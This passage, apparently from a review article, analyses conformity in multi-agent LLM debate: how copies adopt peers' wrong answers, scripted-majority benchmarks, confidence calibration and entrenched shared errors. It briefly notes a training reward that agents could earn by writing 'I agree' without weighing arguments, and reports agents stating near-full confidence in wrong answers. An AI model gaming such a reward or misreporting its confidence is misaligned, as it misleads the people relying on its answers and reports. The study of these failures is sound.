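| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

In the row with one right answer, the other three peers all give the same wrong one. Faced with a three-to-one majority, the agent chose the right answer 89.2% of the time when the majority was right and only 14.0% of the time when it was wrong. When the peers split two against two, the agent chose the right answer more often than it would have by picking between their answers at random, so it did not just count peers.

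Seeing a peer's reasoning does not protect an agent from bad answers either. In a test with a single peer and 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw the answer alone. The rate rose to 78.2% when generic text that solved nothing accompanied the answer, and to 87.0% with a plausible but false argument about the question. The generic text lowered adoption in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the false argument produced the highest rate in all three models tested. These results show that persuasion, like conformity, can spread an error. The rates do not measure how often this happens in ordinary debate, because the experimenters selected the cases and assigned each agent a correct prior answer, which it had actually given only about half the time.

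### What the changes did to the panel's answer

Peers made the average agent more accurate than self-reflection did, but they did not improve the panel's majority vote.

| | Average agent, disputed questions | Panel's vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Self-reflection | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Stance-only | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
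| Full reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full reasoning used 57% more tokens than self-reflection and reached the same panel accuracy. Compared with self-reflection, it made 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right majorities wrong. As in the urn example, the average agent can improve by joining majorities that are already right, without changing the vote. The experiment covered one round of exchange, so it does not show what further rounds would have done.

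Hao and colleagues then tried to prevent harmful adoption. They predicted which agents would adopt a peer's answer from information available at Round 0, without the answer key. Their method ranked a random adopter above a random non-adopter 80% of the time, compared with 66% for a version that predicted harmful adoption specifically. They gave a prompt encouraging independence to the fifth of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. In that group, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial adoption by 2.1 and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Measured accuracy fell by 0.8 points, within the margin of error of nearly three points either way.

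The prompt worked much better when the experimenters used the answer key to restrict it to agents that were right at Round 0 and stable under self-reflection. Among the 20% of those agents most at risk, harmful adoption fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. Encouraging independence helps agents that are right, but a panel in real use has no answer key to identify them.

### Majorities that experimenters plant

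Many studies follow Asch and script the peers' answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning questions on which a model answers after six peers. In its Wrong Guidance protocol, the peers all give the same wrong answer. In the Trust protocol, they answer several earlier questions correctly and then the last one incorrectly. The Doubt protocol reverses this, with wrong answers first and a right one at the end.

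BenchForm's conformity rate is the share of questions that a model got right alone and then got wrong under a given protocol. Across the largest models of five series, it averaged 23.5% for Wrong Guidance, 31.3% for Trust and 47.2% for Doubt. Under Doubt, the peers' last answer is right, so a model that then answers wrongly has moved away from them, which is not conformity in the usual sense. All three rates also rely on a single earlier answer for comparison, and BenchForm has no condition in which the model simply answers again, so some of each rate may be instability.

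Following peers sometimes helped. Qwen2-7B abandoned 95.3% of its right answers under Wrong Guidance, but it also corrected 98.7% of its wrong answers when the peers were right. It seems to have followed the peers almost regardless of what they answered. The larger Qwen2-72B abandoned 28.9% of its right answers and corrected 56.1% of its wrong ones.

A scripted peer also puts an answer into the prompt, and that text may affect the model even without a peer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by removing the peer. Six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered a question, saw six lines such as "The answer is B", and answered again. All six lines asserted whichever wrong option the model had considered most likely. Only the label on each line changed between conditions. The percentages are the shares of right answers that became wrong.

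| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions of an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same from named, conversational peers | 66.8% |
| The same from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

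Hu and Qu call the 66.5% a speaker-free floor and argue that only changes above it depend on who is speaking. By that measure, ordinary peers added nothing and experts added 12.9 points. The effect of repetition could also be mistaken for majority influence. In a separate test with two of the models, a single assertion without a speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six differently named speakers overturned 62.7%.

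Not all of the floor is movement towards the repeated answer. When the six lines asserted the right answer, the models still lost 25.7% of the answers they had got right, so the inserted text evidently made their answers less stable. The models were also small. Even so, the control is useful because other designs lack one like it. Hao and colleagues' stance-only condition, for example, showed each agent its peers and their answers together, so some of the strict conformity they measured may be a response simply to seeing an answer in the prompt.

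*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times, which showed how often it chose each word without peers. For example, GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word for the sentence about a rainforest's destruction was "relentless". Each model then chose among four words 100 times alone, and 100 times after reading that other participants (one, two, five or ten of them) had all picked a word it chose less often. Comparing whole sets of answers distinguishes conformity from instability.

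When ten participants gave the same word, the share of the model's answers that matched it rose by 49 percentage points if the model often wrote that word on its own. If the model had never written the word, the rise was 30 points for a word close in meaning to its favourite, 24 for a moderately close one and zero for a distant one. On average, ten participants had almost the same effect as five. The models varied widely. For words they often wrote on their own, the rise was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

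Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate words that a model already uses with informational influence and words it never wrote with normative influence. The link to normative influence is doubtful, because a model can find a word plausible without having produced it in 100 tries. The zero for distant words suggests little normative influence in this test. Asch's participants often accepted a plainly wrong answer, which these models almost never did. Several words can fit a blank, so a model that changed to the participants' word was not necessarily making a mistake.

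Planting a majority lets experimenters hold the question fixed and change only the number of peers, their labels or their answers, so they can attribute a difference in the model's answers to that change. But the rates they find don't carry over to a real debate, because real panels seldom produce the situation they plant. In Hao and colleagues' debates, only 98 of the 1,466 agents that were right and stable had no peer who agreed with them, while 768 had three. After seeing their peers' stances, 68.4% of those 98 agents adopted a wrong answer, compared with 20.1% of all 1,466.

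Copies also tend to form a wrong majority on questions that are hard or misleading for their model, where an agent with the right answer may be unsure of it. An experimenter can plant a wrong majority on a question that the model would nearly always get right. Scripted peers also never change their answers, and in many designs they give no reasons. In a debate, by contrast, an agent that gives in may at the same time convince one of the peers whose answers it read.

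### Whether it matters that the peers are copies

Copies of one model could conform differently because they know their peers are the same model, or because of the answers that copies tend to give. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested the first possibility. They gave 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families nine tasks, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly on its own. Each model then saw seven scripted peers give the same wrong answer, as a letter without reasons. A sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, and a label beside each answer showed the peer's group.

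Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. With labels, the rates were:

| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The model-family labels come closest to identifying an agent's peers as copies. They raised conformity by about three points over the unlabelled condition, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Soffer and colleagues found a significant rise only in a secondary analysis that excluded Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed far more than the other models without labels. Labelling peers as GPT models lowered conformity by a larger and significant amount. People show a stronger version of this pattern. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, conformity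 rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another.

In Asch's work, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally did not have this effect on the models. Averaged over the three kinds of group, their conformity to a wrong majority from their own group was 16.7% without an ally, 16.4% with an ally from the same group, and 21.4% with an ally from the other group.

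Most of these effects shrank when the models reasoned before answering. Conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the average rates for the model's own group and the other group became 8.1% and 5.6%, neither significantly different from 6.7%. Debating agents usually write out their reasoning, so these lower figures probably better reflect what happens in debate. Ordinary debate prompts also don't specify which model the peers run. The peers in this experiment were only labels attached to scripted letters, so the experiment could not detect any effect of reading text that a real copy had written.

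The answers that copies give may matter more than the fact that they are copies. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's test, models moved furthest towards words they often wrote themselves and not at all towards distant ones. Hu and Qu found a smaller difference in the same direction. Six assertions of the wrong option that a model rated most likely overturned 66.5% of its right answers, compared with 60.7% for six assertions of a randomly chosen wrong option. When copies are wrong, they tend to give one another the wrong answers that their model already rates most likely.

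## Deference to confident peers

An agent choosing between its peers' answers can consider how confident each peer seems, as well as how many peers gave each answer. If it favours the most confident peer without checking the argument, it is still conforming, but this could help if confident peers are more often right.

### Three things called confidence

Suppose that agent D in the shop-price problem writes, "The two changes obviously cancel, so the price was 48 euros. Confidence: 9 out of 10." The reply expresses confidence through a stated number and an assertive tone ("obviously"). A third kind of confidence, the probability that the model assigns to 48, isn't visible in the reply, but an experimenter can estimate it by asking the question many times and counting how often the model answers 48. The three can differ, since the model might answer 48 only four times in ten and still write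 "obviously" and state a 9.

Peers read only text, so they can respond to the number and the tone, but they can respond to the probability only if the debate software calculates it and adds it to the prompt. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, cite earlier studies in which assertive wording disproportionately affected how certain a statement seemed. None of the experiments below varies tone alone.

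Models assign probabilities to words, not to claims, so a probability averaged over a whole reply partly measures how predictable the wording is. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) compared word probabilities with the quality of arguments. GPT-4o-mini wrote arguments for and against student essays, and GPT-5-mini graded them. The best probability measures had rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.39 with the grades of supportive arguments and 0.09 to 0.27 with the grades of critical arguments. These figures overstate how well the method works, because they are the best of many measures tried. The grades are also another model's opinion of the arguments and don't establish whether they were right.

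### Calibration

Deferring to a more confident peer helps only if peers answering the same question differ in confidence, and those that are right are more confident. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so an agent can't use it to choose whom to follow.

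Copies are unlikely to differ in this way because they have the same weights. A question that leads one copy to a confident mistake will probably mislead the others in the same way. If all five copies cancel the percentages and answer 48, all five may well report a confidence of 9. Training on human ratings may add to the problem. Prasad and Nguyen cite evidence that it makes models less well calibrated, and copies share any resulting distortion.

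Deferring to the more confident copies would be unreliable even if their confidence matched the model's true answer probabilities. A vote among copies already estimates those probabilities, so this confidence mostly adds weight to the answer that was already ahead. The more confident copies will be right when the model favours the right answer, but wrong when a misleading question leads it to favour another.

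### Deference in the urn example

In the urn example, each of the five agents starts with counts of 3 right to 2 wrong, so at Round 0 they give, on average, three right answers and two wrong ones. If every answer counts equally, the expected belief stays at 0.6.

If right answers come with higher confidence and agents count each of them twice, the expected counts become 3 + 6 = 9 right and 2 + 2 = 4 wrong, and the belief rises to 9/13, or about 0.69. If agents count wrong answers twice instead, the counts become 3 + 3 = 6 right and 2 + 4 = 6 wrong, and the belief falls to 0.5.

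These results are approximate because they use expected counts. Averaging over every possible set of Round 0 answers gives 0.683 and 0.513. The probability that the panel's vote is right also changes after one round of weighted counting, from 0.683 at Round 0 to 0.787 in the first case and 0.518 in the second.

On a misleading question, a model that starts with counts of 2 right to 3 wrong has a belief of 0.4 in the right answer. If confidence follows the model's most likely answer, wrong answers get double weight. The expected counts then become 4 right and 9 wrong, and the belief in the right answer falls to about 0.31.

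If confidence were this informative, the panel could use it without debating. Counting each right answer twice in the Round 0 vote would let two right answers beat three wrong ones and make the vote right 91.3% of the time. A debate that uses confidence should therefore have to beat a vote that also uses it.

### How much the stated numbers reveal

In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of a model each stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. At Round 0, the numbers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones:

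| Model | Average when right | Average when wrong | Share of answers at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1 | 97.6 | 81.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.6 | 95.0 | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 78.5% |

In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral panels, all ten agents stated the same number. In the urn example, weighting answers by Qwen's averages would raise the belief from 0.6 to about 0.602.

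The agents' stated confidence was also far too high. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less familiar numbers, Ministral's agents stated an average confidence of 98.1 after debate, though only 14.4% of them were right. Confidence was also less informative after debate than after self-reflection, because the gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers was smaller for all three models on both benchmarks. For Qwen on the hard MMLU questions, the gap was 1.4 points after debate and 4.2 after self-reflection. Agents that adopted a peer's wrong answer apparently stated nearly full confidence in it.

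Prasad and Nguyen found that confidence also rises when models argue against each other. Ten models debated six policy motions over three rounds, each defending an assigned side. After each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning. When a model debated its own copy, the average stated chance rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt told both copies that their chance was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. When different models debated, the average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%.

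One side of each debate has to lose, so calibrated estimates of the chance of winning would average 50%. Prasad and Nguyen also report that both sides ended up putting their chances at 75% or higher in 35.0% of the debates between copies and 61.7% of those between different models. Each side had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both could reasonably think they were ahead in a particular debate, and Prasad and Nguyen overstate the point when they call this logically impossible. The averages are better evidence of overconfidence, because both sides could not reasonably think they were ahead on average.

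Seeing an opponent's confidence made little difference. When copies could read each other's stated confidence, the average still rose from 63.5% to 74.2%. However, these agents were each defending a side and estimating their chance of winning, not of being right. The experiment shows that a model's stated confidence can grow without good reason, but it doesn't show how agents on an ordinary panel respond to a peer's confidence in a factual answer.

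### The first peer on the list

The prompts in *The Cost of Consensus* listed the nine peers in descending order of stated confidence. After the last round, agents often matched the answer of the first peer on that list, though less often than they matched the most frequent answer:

| Model and benchmark | Matched the first peer | Matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 67.1% | 73.4% |
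| Qwen, hard MMLU | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 23.1% | 26.5% |
| Ministral, hard MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama, hard MMLU | 66.6% | 70.2% |

One of the paper's interpretations is that agents give extra weight to the first or most confident peer. The design cannot separate these two explanations because the most confident peer always came first. Usually, several peers stated a confidence of 100, and the software's tie-breaking rule decided which of them came first. In those cases, a lean towards the first peer could reflect its position but not higher confidence.

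Agents may also have matched the first peer because they followed the majority, since the first peer usually gave the most frequent answer. On the hard MMLU questions, about 87% of Qwen's agents gave the most frequent answer at Round 0 and 90% did at the end. An agent that matched the majority 85.5% of the time would therefore match a randomly chosen peer roughly 76% of the time, close to the 79.1% observed. Elsewhere, *The Cost of Consensus* concludes that agents followed the majority and that position did not drive their choices. Testing this would require shuffling the peers while keeping each one's number, and then changing the numbers while keeping the order. The paper leaves random ordering to future work.

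### Training copies to state and use confidence

If untrained confidence is uninformative, training might improve it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tries this with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and then five of Llama 3.1 8B, and combines the training with more varied first answers.

The software samples ten initial responses and selects five with as many distinct answers as possible. This increased the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 did not have this effect. At the higher temperature, Qwen often gave the same answer in another style or language, and its accuracy fell.

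The accompanying proof that varied answers help assumes that debate succeeds more often when it starts with more distinct answers. That may not hold if agents favor the answer most of their peers give. Suppose that ten sampled answers to the shop-price problem include seven of 50, which is correct, two of 48 and one of 60. Five answers drawn at random would contain 3.5 right ones on average. A varied selection of five has to include 48 and 60, so at most three can be right. Selecting for variety can therefore hurt when the right answer is common, though it helps when the right answer is rare. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debate was only 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama.

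The second change gives each answer a confidence from 0 to 10 and trains the model to make that number informative. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is proportional to

z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w).

An agent that is right 70% of the time does best by stating a confidence of 0.7. Its average reward is then about −0.61, compared with −0.93 for stating 0.95. Another stage of training rewards right answers after the agent has read its peers' answers and confidence, so that it learns when to follow them.

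During this stage, agents began to ignore their peers and output only a final answer. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". In the published settings, this reward is scaled higher than the one for confidence (5 versus 3). An agent can earn it by using such phrases without weighing anyone's argument.

According to the theorem for this kind of debate, expected belief in the right answer never falls from one round to the next and sometimes rises. The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that more confident answers are more often right. This has to be true within each debate; it isn't enough for confidence to be higher on easy questions than on hard ones. One step in the proof also replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, the same shortcut that gave 0.69 instead of 0.683 above, so a very weak link between confidence and correctness might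 not be enough for the result to hold.

Training strengthened the link between confidence and correctness. On a set of hard questions, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 58% to 75% for Qwen and from 64% to 76% for Llama. But the share of repeated samples that agreed on an answer ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, about 85% of the time for both models, and a vote already uses that information.

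The percentages below average the accuracy on six benchmarks: GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate, five rounds | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied answers, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |
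| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied answers and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Together, the two changes beat the vote by 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. The fairest test of confidence compares the last row with the version trained without the confidence reward, which shows a gain of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. With both changes, Llama's largest gain over the vote was 6.2 points, on GPQA. The training had not used GPQA, so memorised training questions are unlikely to explain that gain.

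Varied first answers alone beat the vote by about one point or less, even though the method used ten initial samples and several more rounds. The comparison also lacks two baselines, a vote among the trained agents and a Round 0 vote weighted by their confidence, so the results show that trained debate can beat an ordinary vote, but not that agents need to read one another to benefit from better confidence.

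The paper's sample debate shows that agents can respond to something other than confidence. When asked which phase of the Moon sets at noon, one agent first answered "full", then switched to the correct answer, "third quarter", after reading the argument of a peer whose confidence was only 2. The agent's own confidence then rose from 3 to 8.

### Filtering peers by confidence

Some systems use confidence to decide which answers an agent reads. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, argue that this can increase conformity. Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so a filter that passes only confident answers may remove a hesitant but correct minority and leave the majority's mistake unopposed. They raise a similar objection to filters based on word probabilities, which measure a text's fluency.

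The mechanism is plausible, and it matches the case in the urn example where wrong answers carry extra weight. The evidence for it is thinner. Wu and colleagues cite Prasad and Nguyen in support, but that experiment filtered no answers and measured confidence in winning. Wu and colleagues also ran CortexDebate, a 2025 system that uses confidence to choose which peers an agent reads, against ordinary debate. These are average accuracies in percent:

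| Model | Mathematics: debate | Mathematics: CortexDebate | Other questions: debate | Other questions: CortexDebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.9 | 56.5 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.3 | 47.8 | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51.1 | 52.9 | 72.0 | 71.7 |

CortexDebate scored lower in five of the eight comparisons, but every difference was under two points. Each benchmark had between 30 and 400 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance and don't show that filtering by confidence harmed performance in general.

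Wu and colleagues' own system ignores confidence. It measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, and a trained controller uses this to choose which peers each agent reads. A second controller adjusts how randomly the agent samples its next reply. With three copies of Qwen3-8B, the system averaged 72.3% on mathematics and 73.7% on other questions, while a plain vote scored 65.2% and 68.2%. It also used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate. But the controllers were trained on questions with known answers, and ordinary debate and the vote had no such training. The main ablations remove a controller or the agents' personas. None replaces similarity with confidence, so the higher scores could come from the training rather than from ignoring confidence.

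## Entrenched errors: how a panel settles on a wrong answer

A panel of copies can finish unanimous and wrong in two ways. All the copies may start with the same wrong answer, as when all five answer 48 to the shop-price problem at Round 0. Or a correct minority may switch to the majority's answer, as when two copies start with 50, the right answer, but change to 48 because the other three started with it.

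These failures need different remedies. A lost minority wrote the right answer at Round 0, so a better rule for choosing among answers could have selected it, and agents that gave way less easily could have kept it. Neither change helps with a shared error, because no agent wrote 50. The panel needs something its members lack, such as a calculator, a reference work or a model with different training. Shared errors are common. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, 49% of the agents that were wrong and stable had no peer with the right answer.

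Both failures can come from the same weakness in a model. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that five copies draw theirs independently. If each is right with probability 0.4, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.4³)(0.6²) + 5(0.4⁴)(0.6) + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317.

The vote is right less often than a single agent, and more copies make it worse. With eleven copies it is right about 25% of the time, and with 101 copies about 2%. How many panels have a right answer to lose depends on how strongly the model favours the wrong one:

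| Chance that each agent is right | No agent right at Round 0 | A minority right | A majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.307 | 0.683 |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 0.605 | 0.317 |
| 0.1 | 0.590 | 0.401 | 0.009 |

At 0.4, most panels contain a right answer that a vote would reject. At 0.1, most contain none.

### Why similar answers reinforce one another

Estornell and Liu (2024) give the main theoretical account of these failures in *Multi-LLM Debate*. Like Hu and colleagues, they assume that a model infers a latent concept behind a question and bases its answer on that concept. In one of their examples, the question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, and the concept is the scene in which a character reads Lincoln's letter aloud.

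If θ stands for a concept, the probability that an agent gives a particular response after reading n others is proportional to

Σ P(response | θ) · P(question | θ) · P(θ) · [P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response n | θ)],

where the sum runs over all concepts. Without the part in square brackets, this is what the agent would do alone. Estornell and Liu call the bracketed part the skew, because it shifts weight towards concepts that also explain what the other agents wrote.

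In the shop-price problem, one concept is that the percentages multiply and the other is that they cancel. Suppose an agent working alone gives the first a probability of 0.6, and each response favours its own concept by two to one. If four responses say 48 and one says 50, together they favour cancelling by 2³, or eight to one, and the agent's belief in multiplying falls to 0.16. If ten copies split in the same proportions, eight to two, their responses favour cancelling by 2⁶, or sixty-four to one, and the belief falls to 0.02.

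Estornell and Liu prove general versions of this result. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that a round of debate changes their most likely concept approaches zero. As more responses point to one concept, the next response comes to depend on that concept alone, regardless of the other responses or even the question. They also define a misconception as a case where the model rates some wrong concept as a better explanation than the true one for more than half of the questions that the true concept generates. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception.

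*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) argues from the same formula that debate can strengthen the right concept when responses are diverse and entrench a misconception when they are correlated. The theorems about identical agents and repeated responses describe what happens as their numbers grow without limit, but real panels usually have three to ten members. Some of Du and colleagues' panels recovered after starting out unanimously wrong. The formula also multiplies the responses together as if each were independent evidence. Four copies that make the same mistake provide little more evidence than one, so an agent that allowed for this would resist the majority better than the theory predicts.

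Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the debate:

- Diversity pruning passes on only the responses that differ most from one another.
- Quality pruning passes on only those most relevant to the question.
- Misconception refutation looks for mistaken ideas in the responses and tries to refute them before the next round.

The software estimates how much texts differ and how relevant they are by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Estornell and Liu report that the changes improved debate on four benchmarks with GPT, Llama and Mistral models. They also prove that diversity pruning makes a panel less likely to converge on a misconception that at least half its members share.

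Diversity pruning can protect a correct minority, because it stops the majority from repeating itself. It can't correct a unanimous error, because if all five copies answer 48, any selection of their answers will contain only 48. Quality pruning has the same limit. It also selects for relevance, which is a weak sign of correctness, since a response that wrongly cancels the percentages is still relevant to the question about the shop's prices. Misconception refutation is the only one of the three that can work when no copy has the right answer, but a copy asked to find the mistake may share it.

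### From a slight bias to a consensus

In the urn model, agents favour each answer in proportion to its support among their peers, so a small lead does not grow on average. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) examines agents that can respond more strongly to their peers, using a physics model of how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up.

Code one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and let m be the panel's average, so that m is 0 when the panel is evenly split. For a large panel of identical agents,

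m(t + 1) = tanh[(J·m(t) + h)/T].

Here J is the strength of conformity, h is the model's own leaning towards one answer, and T is the amount of randomness, which Okawa identifies with the sampling temperature. The function tanh rises steadily and levels off at −1 and +1. Below the threshold of J/T = 1, the panel's answers stay close to what the agents would choose alone, while above it even a tiny leaning can carry the whole panel to one side. An agent would be at the threshold if its chance of giving an answer equalled that answer's share of the panel.

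For example, when T is 1 and h is 0.05, an agent alone picks the favoured answer 52.5% of the time. With J at 0.5, the panel settles at about 55%. With J at 1.5, it settles at about 94% after roughly ten rounds. The equation doesn't depend on whether the favoured answer is right, so conformity above the threshold amplifies good and bad leanings equally.

Okawa looked for this pattern in two tasks, each with seven rounds of debate. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios, and she measured how much they invested in American companies. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and she measured how often they preferred replies from their own model. At temperatures below 0.5, panels reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds and performed worse. They were less likely to do so at higher temperatures. The transition was sharp, and a shift of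 about 0.1 in temperature could tip a panel into a biased decision. In separate experiments on artificial tasks, the transition was smoother, as the theory predicts for small panels.

But raising the temperature does not reliably solve the problem. In *The Cost of Consensus*, raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 made ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B disagree more on hard MMLU questions before debate (Round 0), and the share of panels with at least one right answer rose from 75.3% to 80.3%. After debate, agreement was still about three points lower at the higher temperature (87.2% against 90.1%), but accuracy was only one point higher (61.7% against 60.7%), and that difference was not statistically significant.

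### Ten copies with and without peers

*The Cost of Consensus*, by Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna, measures how often debating agents abandon right answers. Ten copies of one model answered at Round 0 and revised twice. Each agent saw all nine peers' answers and shortened reasoning, with a prompt warning that the peers "may be wrong". In the self-correction control, each agent received the same prompt but no peer responses. In another control, each agent received reasoning about unrelated problems, to show the effect of irrelevant extra text.

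The percentages below are the accuracy of the panel's vote after the second revision, except for the single agent.

| Benchmark and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
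| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, although neither of the differences for Llama was statistically significant. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, reasoning about other problems helped more than reasoning about the problem being solved. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated text may have included useful examples of arithmetic.

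Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, but every other row of results comes from 100 questions, run three times. The paper treats the repeats as 300 separate cases, so its margins of error of five or six points are too narrow. The ranking also depends on the settings. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen's self-correction score on hard MMLU fell to 60.0%, slightly below the score for debate.

The next table shows how individual agents changed their answers during debate. The first column of figures is the share of right answers that agents abandoned from one round to the next, and the second is the share of wrong answers they corrected. Agreement is the percentage of agents that gave the panel's most common answer at the end.

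| Benchmark and model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Agreement after debate | Agreement after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9 | 18.8 | 83.5 | 73.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0 | 10.7 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9 | 8.0 | 67.6 | 46.5 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen | 12.9 | 18.9 | 90.1 | 81.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral | 14.8 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
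| Hard MMLU, Llama | 21.4 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 64.0 |

In three rows, the share of wrong answers that agents corrected was larger than the share of right answers they abandoned. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that peer exchange helped these agents and that the gain was then lost in the vote, but this doesn't follow because the two rates apply to different numbers of agents. When 60% of Qwen's agents are right on hard MMLU before debate, abandoning 12.9% of right answers lowers that share by 7.7 percentage points, and correcting 18.9% of wrong answers raises it by 7.6. The changes nearly cancel out, and about 60% of the agents were right after debate.

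Ministral's agents agreed less after debate than after self-correction, so their 70% on GSM-Hard, the most dramatic figure in the study, does not reflect conformity to a wrong answer. The peers' text seems to have disrupted their calculations, and the panel's accuracy fell from 27.7% at Round 0 to 18.3% after one exchange. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, peers barely affected the rate at which agents abandoned right answers, which was 6.9% in debate, 6.2% in self-correction and 7.1% with unrelated text.

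The paper also reports a "modal sycophancy" rate of up to 85.5%, which it defines as the chance that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the majority's answer. But the figures count every agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority, including those that already agreed with it. The control with unrelated text confirms this. Its "majority" answers came from other questions, and on four-option questions about 25% of agents matched them, as expected by chance. The rate also includes agents that matched a correct majority, which is not a mistake.

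### Right answers that the panel does not choose

In *The Cost of Consensus*, the oracle gap (how often at least one agent is right, minus how often the panel is) ranged from 5.7 points for Qwen to 32.3 for Ministral, both on GSM-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the gap to conformity and call the matching rate, which is how often agents match the majority, its strongest predictor. Their own figures contradict this. The largest gap occurred where the matching rate was lowest (26.5%), and across the six rows the gap tends to be larger where the matching rate is lower.

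On hard MMLU, the gap was in fact larger without peers:

| Model | Some agent right: debate | Oracle gap: debate | Some agent right: self-correction | Oracle gap: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 74.3% | 13.7 | 87.7% | 21.0 |
| Ministral | 81.0% | 19.0 | 88.0% | 22.7 |
| Llama | 69.3% | 24.3 | 89.3% | 41.7 |

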